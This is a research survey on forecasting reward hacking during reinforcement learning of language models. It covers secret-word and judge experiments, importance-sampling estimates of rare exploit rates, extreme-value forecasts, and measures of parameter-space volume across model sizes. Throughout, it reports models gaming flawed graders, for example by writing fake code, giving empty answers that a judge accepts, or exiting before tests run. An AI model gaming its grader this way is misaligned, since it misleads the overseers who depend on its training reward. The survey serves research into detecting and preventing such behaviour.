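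The first, second and fourth columns of the table give the published results. The third column is the baseline frequency times 128, and the last is the third column times the number of steps.

| Secret word | Baseline frequency | Expected uses per step at the start | Steps until half of the stories used it | Expected uses by then at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 | over 20 |
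| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 26 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | – |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to find, and that rare ones only take longer. The main evidence is the word "Tuesday", which has little to do with ancient forests but appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, and its share was still rising.

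The claim extends well beyond the data, since the experiment tested no word with a baseline frequency below 0.16%. The baselines are also uncertain, because the three lowest are consistent with counts of only 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories. If "Tuesday" appeared once in 640, the 95% Wilson interval for its frequency is 0.03% to 0.88%, which includes the estimates for "Copper" and "Ocean". Each word was also timed only once, so the seed may explain part of the difference between words.

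The results of the two experiments seem to conflict. In the judge experiment, no exploit won with an exposure below 1.92. In the secret-word experiment, when the grader credited every use of the word, "Copper" and "Ocean" took over with exposures of 0.4 and 0.6, in less than a sixth of the time. The product of exposure and onset was nearly constant for the judges, at about 280, but for the secret words it fell from 110 to 18 as the words became rarer.

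These numbers are relevant to how long a very rare exploit would take to become common. If training multiplied an exploit's frequency by a fixed factor at each step, the time would grow with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the exploit's starting frequency. An exploit that started at 0.001% would then take less than three times as long to reach half of the rollouts as one that started at 1%. If the growth rate were instead proportional to the number of rewards per step, the time would grow roughly as $1/p$, and the rarer exploit would take about 1,000 times as long.

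The judge experiment fits the $1/p$ rule within its narrow range. The secret words fall between the two rules. "Midnight" was a fifth as common as "Forgotten" and took 1.6 times as long, while "Copper" was a fifth as common as "Midnight" and took 2.5 times as long. The table doesn't clearly show the flattening that Prime Intellect describes below a frequency of 1%, because "Tuesday" was half as common as "Copper" and took at least 55 more steps.

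Differences between the recipes could explain much of the disagreement. Prime Intellect used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate in the judge experiment, so each update could change the policy more. Every story also answered the same prompt, so every reward acted on the same response. The two experiments also define onset differently, as half of all outputs in one and a rise of 5 percentage points in the other. The policies had similar sizes, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the exposure an exploit needs seems to vary widely between recipes even when model size hardly changes.

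### When an easy task doesn't prevent an exploit

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the task. In these runs, the prompt asked for a short text that followed rules, such as having exactly five sentences, and the secret word was "silver". The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for following the rules and a hidden score for using the word:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}.$$

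When a text had to follow every rule to get any visible score, the model almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of the texts by step 38. When the score depended only on the easiest rule, the model succeeded from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps to reach that level. It took 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the model could gradually improve its visible score.

The two experiments combined rewards differently, which explains why easy problems prevented exploits in the judge experiment while the secret word spread quickly on the easiest task. The judges gave the same reward to every answer they accepted, so an exploit earned no more than a correct solution. In the "silver" runs, using the word earned a reward on top of the score for following the rules. Once every text followed the rules, using the word was the only way left to score above average.

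As models become more capable, honest solutions may replace exploits that earn the same reward, but they won't replace exploits that earn more. For example, a coding agent that gets a bonus for short programs could still gain from an exploit that shortens its code, even after it has learned to pass every test.

### Rewarded exploits that fade

Nonzero exposure doesn't guarantee that an exploit will spread. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on long sums. The grader accepted correct answers and any output that contained a chosen phrase. For each phrase, the researchers measured how often it appeared before training and calculated its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs with the phrase would have under a perfect grader. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase tend to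 be correct more often than those without it.

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage ruined the model because training reinforced a way of answering that led to wrong sums. When the trigger word was "python", the model began to write fake code with invented results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader.

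Among the rarer phrases, those with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the correct answers. Those with a negative advantage became even rarer and did no harm, although the grader rewarded every output that contained them, probably because training also reinforced correct answers, which seldom included these phrases. Their decline is evidence against the view that every exploit with a nonzero probability will eventually take over. Egashira and colleagues drew their phrases from those that appeared in 5–15% of outputs, so even the rare ones were about thirty times as common as "Tuesday".

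The number of prompts on which an exploit works matters too. *Wrong the Same Way* studies a very small network that learns 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, which left the grader's error rate unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers held an average of 12.8% of the probability that the network gave to accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, the share averaged 16.0% after training, although it ranged from 2% to 56% between seeds and was below the starting value in half of them.

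The network uses the same parameters for all problems, so when the grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, that answer also becomes less probable on the others. An exploit that works on only a few prompts can become less probable in this way, while one that works on nearly all prompts is seldom rejected. The learning rate also matters. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer gained in all ten seeds, and its share rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

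Two exploits with the same average exposure can thus have different outcomes, which is consistent with *SimHack*'s finding that the initial rate of hacking alone doesn't determine when hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar differences among biases that researchers planted in language-model judges. Policies tended to exploit biases about tone and wording early and a bias towards self-praise later, which the researchers link to how closely each bias is related to the task.

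Chance also affects which exploits training finds. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge graded answers with only a yes or a no. Five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. For such a recipe, even a complete list of exposures would give at best the probability that a run collapses.

### Estimating propensities too small to count

Measuring an exploit's exposure requires estimating its propensity, and counting becomes impractical when the exploit is rare. A researcher needs about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit with propensity $p$ at least once, which is 300,000 samples for a propensity of 0.001%. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples per checkpoint and set of problems, because with 256 rollouts per step an exploit had to make up about 0.75% of them to reach the lowest exposure at which an exploit won. With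 100,000 rollouts per step, an exploit would reach the same exposure at a propensity of about 0.002%.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model produces an exploit. Researchers sample from an altered model that produces the exploit more often, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model begins its reasoning in a particular way once in 100 attempts and the original does so once in a million, each exploit that follows this opening counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

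The research group EleutherAI applied this method to coding exploits in April 2026. Its estimate of the exploit probability over a set of problems $T$ is

$$\hat p(E\mid T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t}E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p_n(y_i\mid t)}{q_n(y_i\mid t)}.$$

Each problem $t$ has $m_t$ attempts. In attempt $i$, the altered model writes the first $n$ words of the reasoning, $y_i$, and the original model completes it as $x_i$. The value of $E_t(x_i)$ is 1 if the result is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability of the opening $y_i$ under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

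The researchers made the altered model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning. When this copy then reasoned about a problem, its reasoning often led towards an exploit but still resembled the original model's. The researchers also fine-tuned the model under study on a separate set of exploits, so that its exploit rate rose gradually. They used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it took less compute and was more predictable. At several checkpoints, they compared the estimates with the exploit rates they measured by direct sampling.

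| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The later estimates above 1 are not valid probabilities. They can occur because a few attempts with large weights dominate the average.

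The early errors arose because the altered model mostly produced deliberate exploits, while most early exploits by the model under study were closer to accidents. The altered model's reasoning usually planned the exploit openly, but the other model's was mostly ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploiting code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits by the model under study had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

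*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the altered model rarely takes a route that the original model often takes, most samples miss it and the estimate is too low. Occasionally a sample takes that route, and its huge weight makes the estimate jump. The formula is correct on average, but a typical estimate can be far too low. Underestimating is the dangerous error in a forecast of exploits, because an estimate 1,000 times too low would turn an exposure of 2 into 0.002.

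The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used their slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would exceed a rate of 10%. The predictions scored 0.90 with the shortest series of checkpoints and 1.00 with one more, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the task was easy. No exploit emerged in ten of the 16 cases, and eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits. In a real run, a developer would have to predict which exploits will spread within the same model and which won't. The method also needs examples of each exploit, or of something similar, so it could miss a new kind.

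Estimates have been more accurate for behaviour that is simpler to elicit. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models give harmful answers to harmful questions. They sampled answers from an altered model, which they made less likely to refuse by adding a vector to the original model's activations. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they also blended the altered model's predictions with the original's, or switched back to the original partway through an answer. The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

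Single answers without reasoning are probably easier to cover than long coding attempts, which can reach an exploit in many ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered one, and shifts effort towards informative partial outputs as they develop. A search that finds one exploit is less useful because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure doesn't give its probability.

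Small changes in a prompt can also shift the probability by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without changing its meaning. On one question, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful rewrite. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but the size of the shift shows that a propensity estimated from a few prompts could be badly wrong for a whole training set.

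### Forecasting the most exploitable prompts

If the propensity varies this much between prompts, a few unusual prompts may produce most of the early exploits, and a small sample of prompts could miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for a similar problem, which is to predict the worst response among many future user queries from a small test set. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They then convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score:

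$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx A\psi + B.$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that about one query in $n$ will exceed:

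$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + B}{A}.$$

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the line implies that it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 would then have a probability above about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 would have one above about 2%.

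Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Angell and colleagues later combined their own importance-sampling estimates with extreme-value theory and accurately predicted the worst cases among held-out queries.

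A developer could apply the same method to training prompts by measuring the propensity on 1,000 of them and forecasting the highest values among 100,000. The forecast would hold only for the starting policy, because each training step changes the propensities. It also assumes that the sampled prompts are typical of the rest, and it is sensitive to which prompts are sampled because the method fits only ten scores. Even a highly exploitable prompt would not necessarily start an exploit that spreads, since the results of *Wrong the Same Way* suggest that the other prompts may suppress it.

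### From exposure to the onset in a large run

If an exploit needs a fixed number of rewards, its exposure gives a rough forecast of its onset. Suppose the policy produces an exploit in 2% of rollouts, the grader accepts it 60% of the time, and each step has 256 rollouts. This gives about 3 rewarded exploits per step. If the exploit needs 500 rewards, which is within the range that Lyu and colleagues observed, it reaches that number near step 160. Their fitted line gives an earlier onset, near step 90, because it accounts for the exploit becoming more common during training.

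The next table repeats the simpler calculation for a much rarer exploit.

| Rollouts per step | Propensity | Acceptance | Rewarded exploits per step | Steps to 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2% | 60% | 3.1 | about 160 |
| 256 | 0.001% | 60% | 0.0015 | about 326,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 60% | 0.6 | about 830 |

The rare exploit would never appear in a run of ordinary length with 256 rollouts per step, but with 100,000 it could become the dominant behavior within 1,000 steps. A small run could therefore look safe only because it produces too few rollouts, even if the large model is no more likely than the small one to use the exploit in any given rollout.

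This conclusion assumes that the required number of rewards doesn't change with the size of the batch or the model, which hasn't been tested. Training software often averages the update over all the rollouts in a step, and *SimHack* models the update as an average too. At the same learning rate, one rewarded exploit among 100,000 rollouts would then have about 1/390 of the effect of one among 256. The exploit would need about 195,000 rewards instead of 500, which would move the predicted onset from step 830 back to about step 326,000. With many recipes, the onset would fall between these two steps, since developers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch.

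There is even less evidence about model size. A larger model might need fewer rewards to learn an exploit, or its honest solutions might compete more strongly with the exploit. Lyu and colleagues used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 256 rollouts per step throughout, so their count of 234 to 804 rewards comes from only one model size and one batch size. A direct test would seed the same exploit in policies of several sizes, adjust the doses until the exposures matched, and compare how many rewards each policy collected before onset.

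## Probes and theory of parameter space as networks grow

Exposure describes the start of training. Another way to predict exploits is to look at where training could end, by comparing the volume of weight settings that exploit the grader with the volume of those that do the task. If training tends to end in the larger region, volume would help predict the exploit-run share, especially if the exploits' share of the volume stayed the same as models grew.

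### Measuring the volume of a behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around one trained network, which they call the anchor. To decide whether another network behaves like the anchor, they compare the two networks' outputs on a set of inputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The network counts as similar if the average divergence is below a cut-off, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The neighbourhood contains every weight setting that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the cut-off.

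The next step is to measure how far this neighbourhood extends. The researchers choose a random direction $u$ in the space of all $d$ parameters and search for the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the cut-off. They repeat this for many directions and combine the radii:

$$V=\frac{|S^{d-1}|}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^d\big].$$

Here $|S^{d-1}|$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. With two parameters, the formula gives π times the average squared radius.

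The exponent $d$ makes the average very hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million parameters, a direction with a 1% longer radius contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. A few long directions therefore account for almost all the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with half of its semi-axes 100 times as long as the other half. Nearly every random direction has a component along the short semi-axes, so a typical radius is only 1.4 times their length, while a sphere of the same volume would have a radius ten times their length. With just 1,000 parameters, a typical sample would underestimate the volume by a factor of about 10^850.

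Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling of directions instead of outputs. They use a matrix to stretch each random direction towards flat ones, in which the weights can move far without changing the behaviour, and then correct for the stretching. For large networks they build the matrix from records that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps of each weight's squared gradients. The estimate is still usually too low, but the chance that it is too high by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$. When two matrices give different estimates, the higher one is almost certainly closer to the truth.

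Some weights have no effect on the network's outputs for the test inputs, so the neighbourhood extends infinitely far in their directions. To keep the volume finite, the researchers weight each point by its probability density at initialisation. The volume then equals the probability that a randomly initialised network would behave like the trained one.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 orders of magnitude per parameter.

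They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while it still learned the training images. The poisoned network had the larger volume until about step 30,000 but ended with the smaller one. An exploit and an honest solution can likewise score the same in training but differently on a hidden test. But the poisoned network had to learn something extra, whereas an exploit such as exiting before the tests run is usually simpler than solving the task, so the exploit could easily have the larger volume.

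### How fast the volume shrinks

A volume estimate depends on the cut-off, and the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, describes how. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that affects only the slowly varying logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, making the tolerance $k$ times larger multiplies the volume by $k^{\lambda}$. The local version of the coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced, counts only weight settings close to one trained network.

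Two small examples show what $\lambda$ measures. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the acceptable weights form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. A network in which every parameter mattered in this way would have $\lambda=d/2$. Real networks have lower values because many changes to their weights have little or no effect.

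The coefficient $\lambda$ also measures complexity. A behaviour with a high $\lambda$ loses volume quickly as the tolerance tightens, so the weights must be set precisely to produce it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed grew linearly with its estimated $\lambda$. The researchers caution that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and that nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large language model.

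The coefficient $\lambda$ also doesn't determine the size of a region, because it leaves out the constant $c$. Suppose region A has volume $0.001\,\varepsilon$ and region B has volume $\varepsilon^2$. Region A has the lower coefficient, but B is larger at any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above 0.001.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cut-off for Pythia 31M, the volume shrank at a rate consistent with the maximum exponent, $d/2$, which studies of the learning coefficient don't find in practice. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using divergence instead of training loss, or from weighting the volume by the initial distribution. An exploit's exponent could therefore be quite different for weights that earn the same reward than for weights that produce the same outputs.

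Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They study an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every weight setting and lowers it as the regret rises, where regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy. Suppose the reward is the proxy reward, $E$ is a region of exploits and $H$ is a region of honest solutions. After $n$ rollouts, their formula implies odds of roughly

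$$\frac{P(E)}{P(H)}\approx e^{-n(G_E-G_H)}\,n^{\lambda_H-\lambda_E},$$

where $G_E$ and $G_H$ are the regrets. If the honest solution earns 0.1 more reward but its coefficient is higher by 50, the learner prefers the exploit until about 4,200 rollouts and the honest solution afterwards. If the two earn the same reward, there is no such switch. The simpler behaviour becomes ever more probable as $n$ grows.

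To test the theory, the researchers trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. In some training levels the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The network first learned to move up and left regardless of where the cheese was, and later learned to go to the cheese. As the theory predicts, $\lambda$ rose sharply whenever the regret fell. Moving up and left resembles a shortcut learned before the real task, except that here it earned less reward than going to the cheese.

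The estimates are far too rough to give odds. For the first of these policies, the estimate of $\lambda$ was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 seeds. After 10,000 rollouts, a change of 5.7 would shift the odds by about 23 orders of magnitude. The estimate also drifted downwards late in every run while the policy hardly changed, so the same behaviour doesn't always have the same coefficient.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

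Raw log-volumes can't be compared between model sizes because they grow with the number of parameters. If a network 100 times larger than Pythia 31M also lost 12 orders of magnitude per parameter, its volume would be 1 in 10^36,000,000,000. This drop would reflect only the number of parameters, not how complex or likely the behaviour was.

The table compares some ways to correct for size, using invented numbers for an exploit and an honest solution in the same model.

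| | 31 million parameters | 3.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log₁₀ volume, exploit | −360,000,000 | −36,000,000,000 |
| Log₁₀ volume, honest solution | −360,000,001 | −36,000,000,100 |
| Log₁₀ volume per parameter, either one | −11.6 | −11.6 |
| Ratio of the two log-volumes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference between the log-volumes | 1 | 100 |
| Odds of the exploit, if volume decides | 10 to 1 | 10^100 to 1 |

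Dividing the log-volume by the number of parameters $d$ makes the networks look alike, but it hides the difference in log-volume that determines the odds. It can also make networks look different when the probability of the behaviour is the same, because adding weights that have no effect increases $d$ and moves the log-volume per parameter closer to zero. The average number of bits needed to store each weight, which Urdshals and colleagues relate to $\lambda/d$, has the same drawback. The ratio of the two log-volumes doesn't work either, because both numbers are so large that even a decisive difference between them barely changes it.

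The difference between the log-volumes is the most useful of these quantities because anything that affects both regions equally, including unused weights, cancels out, leaving the log odds. In the theory of Elliott and colleagues, the odds similarly depend on the difference $\lambda_H-\lambda_E$ rather than on a ratio.

This difference may change as models grow. In the table it grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a modest preference in the small model becomes a near certainty in the large one. If the exploit and the honest solution instead differed only in a small mechanism that needed the same number of weights at every size, the difference could stay at 1. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements at several sizes.

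Current methods are far too inaccurate for this. An error of 0.01% in a log-volume of 360 million is 36,000 orders of magnitude, while the difference in the first column is 1. Subtracting one estimate from the other doesn't bound the difference, because both are lower bounds and may be too low by different amounts.

By the same arithmetic, volume does not easily explain why seed sweeps give mixed results. Seven of the ten unpenalised runs in Jiang and colleagues' study ended in hacking. If volume alone decided the outcome, the hacking region would have to be 2.3 times as large as everything else that training could reach, a difference of only 0.37 orders of magnitude in a model with 4 billion parameters. Such a close match is possible, but luck in sampling early in training seems a likelier explanation.

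### Whether training follows volume

The idea that training ends in a region of parameter space about as often as the region's share of the volume would predict is a form of the volume hypothesis. Researchers originally proposed the hypothesis to explain why networks that fit their training data usually also do well on new data. Their explanation was that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up more space. The usual test compares gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the training data.

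Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences on where training ends. For regions A and B with equally low training loss,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}}_{\text{volume}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}}_{\text{density}}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the volume under the initial distribution, and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability of the weights in a region. The equation always holds. The volume hypothesis is that the density term is small compared with the volume term. There is good reason to doubt this for exploits, since exposure would affect the density term.

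Experiments on the original hypothesis have produced conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes one set of experiments, with at most 32 training examples, in which guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent. In another set, with many more training examples, the largest regions did as well as gradient descent or better, but in one case the effect disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

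Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between. They used image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. Their method is a random walk through the possible networks that increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The number of networks with each combination is calculated from how strongly the walk must avoid it to visit all combinations equally. As the training set grew from 30 to 600 examples, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank.

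More data may therefore make volume a better guide, but it also changes the volumes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that the hypothesis concerns which regions are largest for a given dataset and doesn't predict how their absolute volumes change as the dataset grows. A large run usually trains on more problems than a small one, so the regions would differ even if the models were the same size.

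In wide networks, gradient descent can generalise well even when most of the parameter volume that fits the data does not. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified network that reconstructs a matrix from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices. It proves that as the network gets wider, guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the measurements, becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. Roughly, each entry of the product becomes a sum of many random terms, so the entries end up almost independent and knowing the measured ones barely helps predict the others. Gradient descent still generalises well in this setting.

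Depth has the opposite effect. For networks without nonlinear functions between the layers, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so it is unclear whether their volumes would grow or shrink. The proofs also show that volumes measured accurately at every size could follow a clear trend while the results of actual training followed a different one.

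### What stays the same as networks widen

The best evidence that networks behave consistently across sizes comes from how training proceeds, not from volumes in parameter space. This consistency depends on the parametrisation, which specifies how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. Greg Yang and colleagues developed maximal update parametrisation, or μP, so that each training step changes the network's internal activations by about the same amount at any width. Developers can then find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

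In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas and colleagues compared networks of different widths that learned from a steady supply of new data. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves, similar internal representations, and matching predictions on individual test examples. This agreement lasted throughout training on a simple image task, but on harder tasks, including language modelling, the networks diverged more and more as training continued.

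The researchers trace this divergence to two effects. One is random variation from the initial weights. It decreases in proportion to width, and averaging several networks can remove it. The other remains after averaging, so an averaged group of narrow networks still does worse than a single wide one. Training a small model with more seeds would therefore not close the gap with a large one.

Reinforcement-learning runs that share a pretrained model mostly lack the source of variation across seeds that the first effect might reduce in wider models.

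Sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction, can also stay the same as networks get wider. If the curvature in some direction is $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, a gradient descent step multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta h$. When $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the steps overshoot by more and more, so $2/\eta$ acts as a limit on the sharpness that training can sustain. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that under μP the sharpness settles close to this limit at every width. Under the neural tangent parametrisation, in which activations change less in wider networks, sharpness falls as width increases.

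Volume can change as a network widens even if sharpness stays constant. Near a simple minimum, the volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_1h_2\cdots h_d}$, where each $h_i$ is the curvature along a different axis. Sharpness is only the largest of these curvatures, and a wider network has more of them. Sharpness also doesn't distinguish an exploit from an honest solution, since training can bring the sharpness of both to the same limit.

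These results could still help a developer compare exploits across model sizes. With a suitable parametrisation, the small and large runs would at least learn at comparable speeds, which removes one reason for exploits to start at different points in training. But the studies trained networks from scratch by showing them correct answers, so they provide no evidence that the exploit-run share stays the same when width changes, let alone when depth and pretraining data change with it.

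### What changes around pretrained weights

Reinforcement learning often moves a model only a short distance from its pretrained weights, so the volume of nearby weights that produce a behaviour is more relevant than the probability of drawing that behaviour from random initial weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured a quantity of this kind and found that it changes considerably with model size.

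They added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and checked how often the result scored better on a task. If $s(\theta)$ is the model's score with weights $\theta$, the solution density for an improvement of at least $m$ is

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

where each component of the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.005. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. The improved models also became more specialised, so the noise that helped most on one task was less likely to help on others. Gan and Isola compare the search for a better small model to looking for a needle in a haystack, and describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of task experts.

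The density is a probability, so it is easier to compare than a raw volume, but model size still affects the comparison. Noise of 0.005 per weight moves a 32-billion-parameter model about eight times as far in total as a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The measure also counts improvements over the model's own score, so it depends on how much room the model has to improve.

A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning. Gan and Isola also built a method that combines the answers of the 50 best of several thousand noisy models by vote. For a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of its accuracy came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. The density of "experts" therefore partly measures how easily a model can adapt to the grader.

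In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) question whether nearby experts explain these gains. They left the weights unchanged and gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They then selected the best copies and combined their answers by vote, as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. When both methods used 5,000 copies, their results were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

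This undermines the explanation for the gains more than it undermines the measured trend in density. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. But they found that small amounts of weight noise mainly shift the probabilities of tokens. If noise produces exploits in the same way, the number of nearby models that exploit may largely reflect how close the original model already is to producing the exploit. Measuring the original model's propensity to exploit would then give much of the same information with less compute.

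Small changes seem to be enough for many new behaviours. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 models by learning one vector per layer and adding it to that layer's activations for every input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching the 74.5% they obtained with LoRA. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this meant training about 40,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

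An exploit that works the same way on every problem, such as replacing the test function, might need only a shift of this kind once the model knows how to write the code. That would help explain why models can learn it quickly. It could also make volume easier to estimate, because researchers could compare exploits and honest solutions in the space of possible shifts instead of the space of all weights. The number of dimensions would still grow with width and depth, but much more slowly than the number of parameters. A shift works less well when a model has to learn something new. When Gröger and colleagues took only the part of a LoRA update common to all inputs, it kept 92% of the gain for simple rules such as repeating the last word, but 74% for arbitrary codes.

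### The missing measurement of exploit volume

No one appears to have published measurements of an exploit's volume at several model sizes. EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their estimator, ran the closest experiment, which tested whether local volume could identify misaligned models. The researchers expected models with hidden goals to have smaller volumes, meaning that noise in the weights would change their behaviour more. On average, the noise changed their behaviour slightly less, and volume distinguished them poorly from models without hidden goals.

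A second test measured how well local volume could pick out unusual inputs. The two versions of the method scored 0.38 and 0.57, and the best method based on activations scored 0.76, where chance is 0.5. EleutherAI had also obtained negative results when it used local volume to study which solutions networks tend to learn, and said it had no plans to continue the work. Neither test involved reward exploits or a range of model sizes, but both suggest that volume is a weak signal even within one model.

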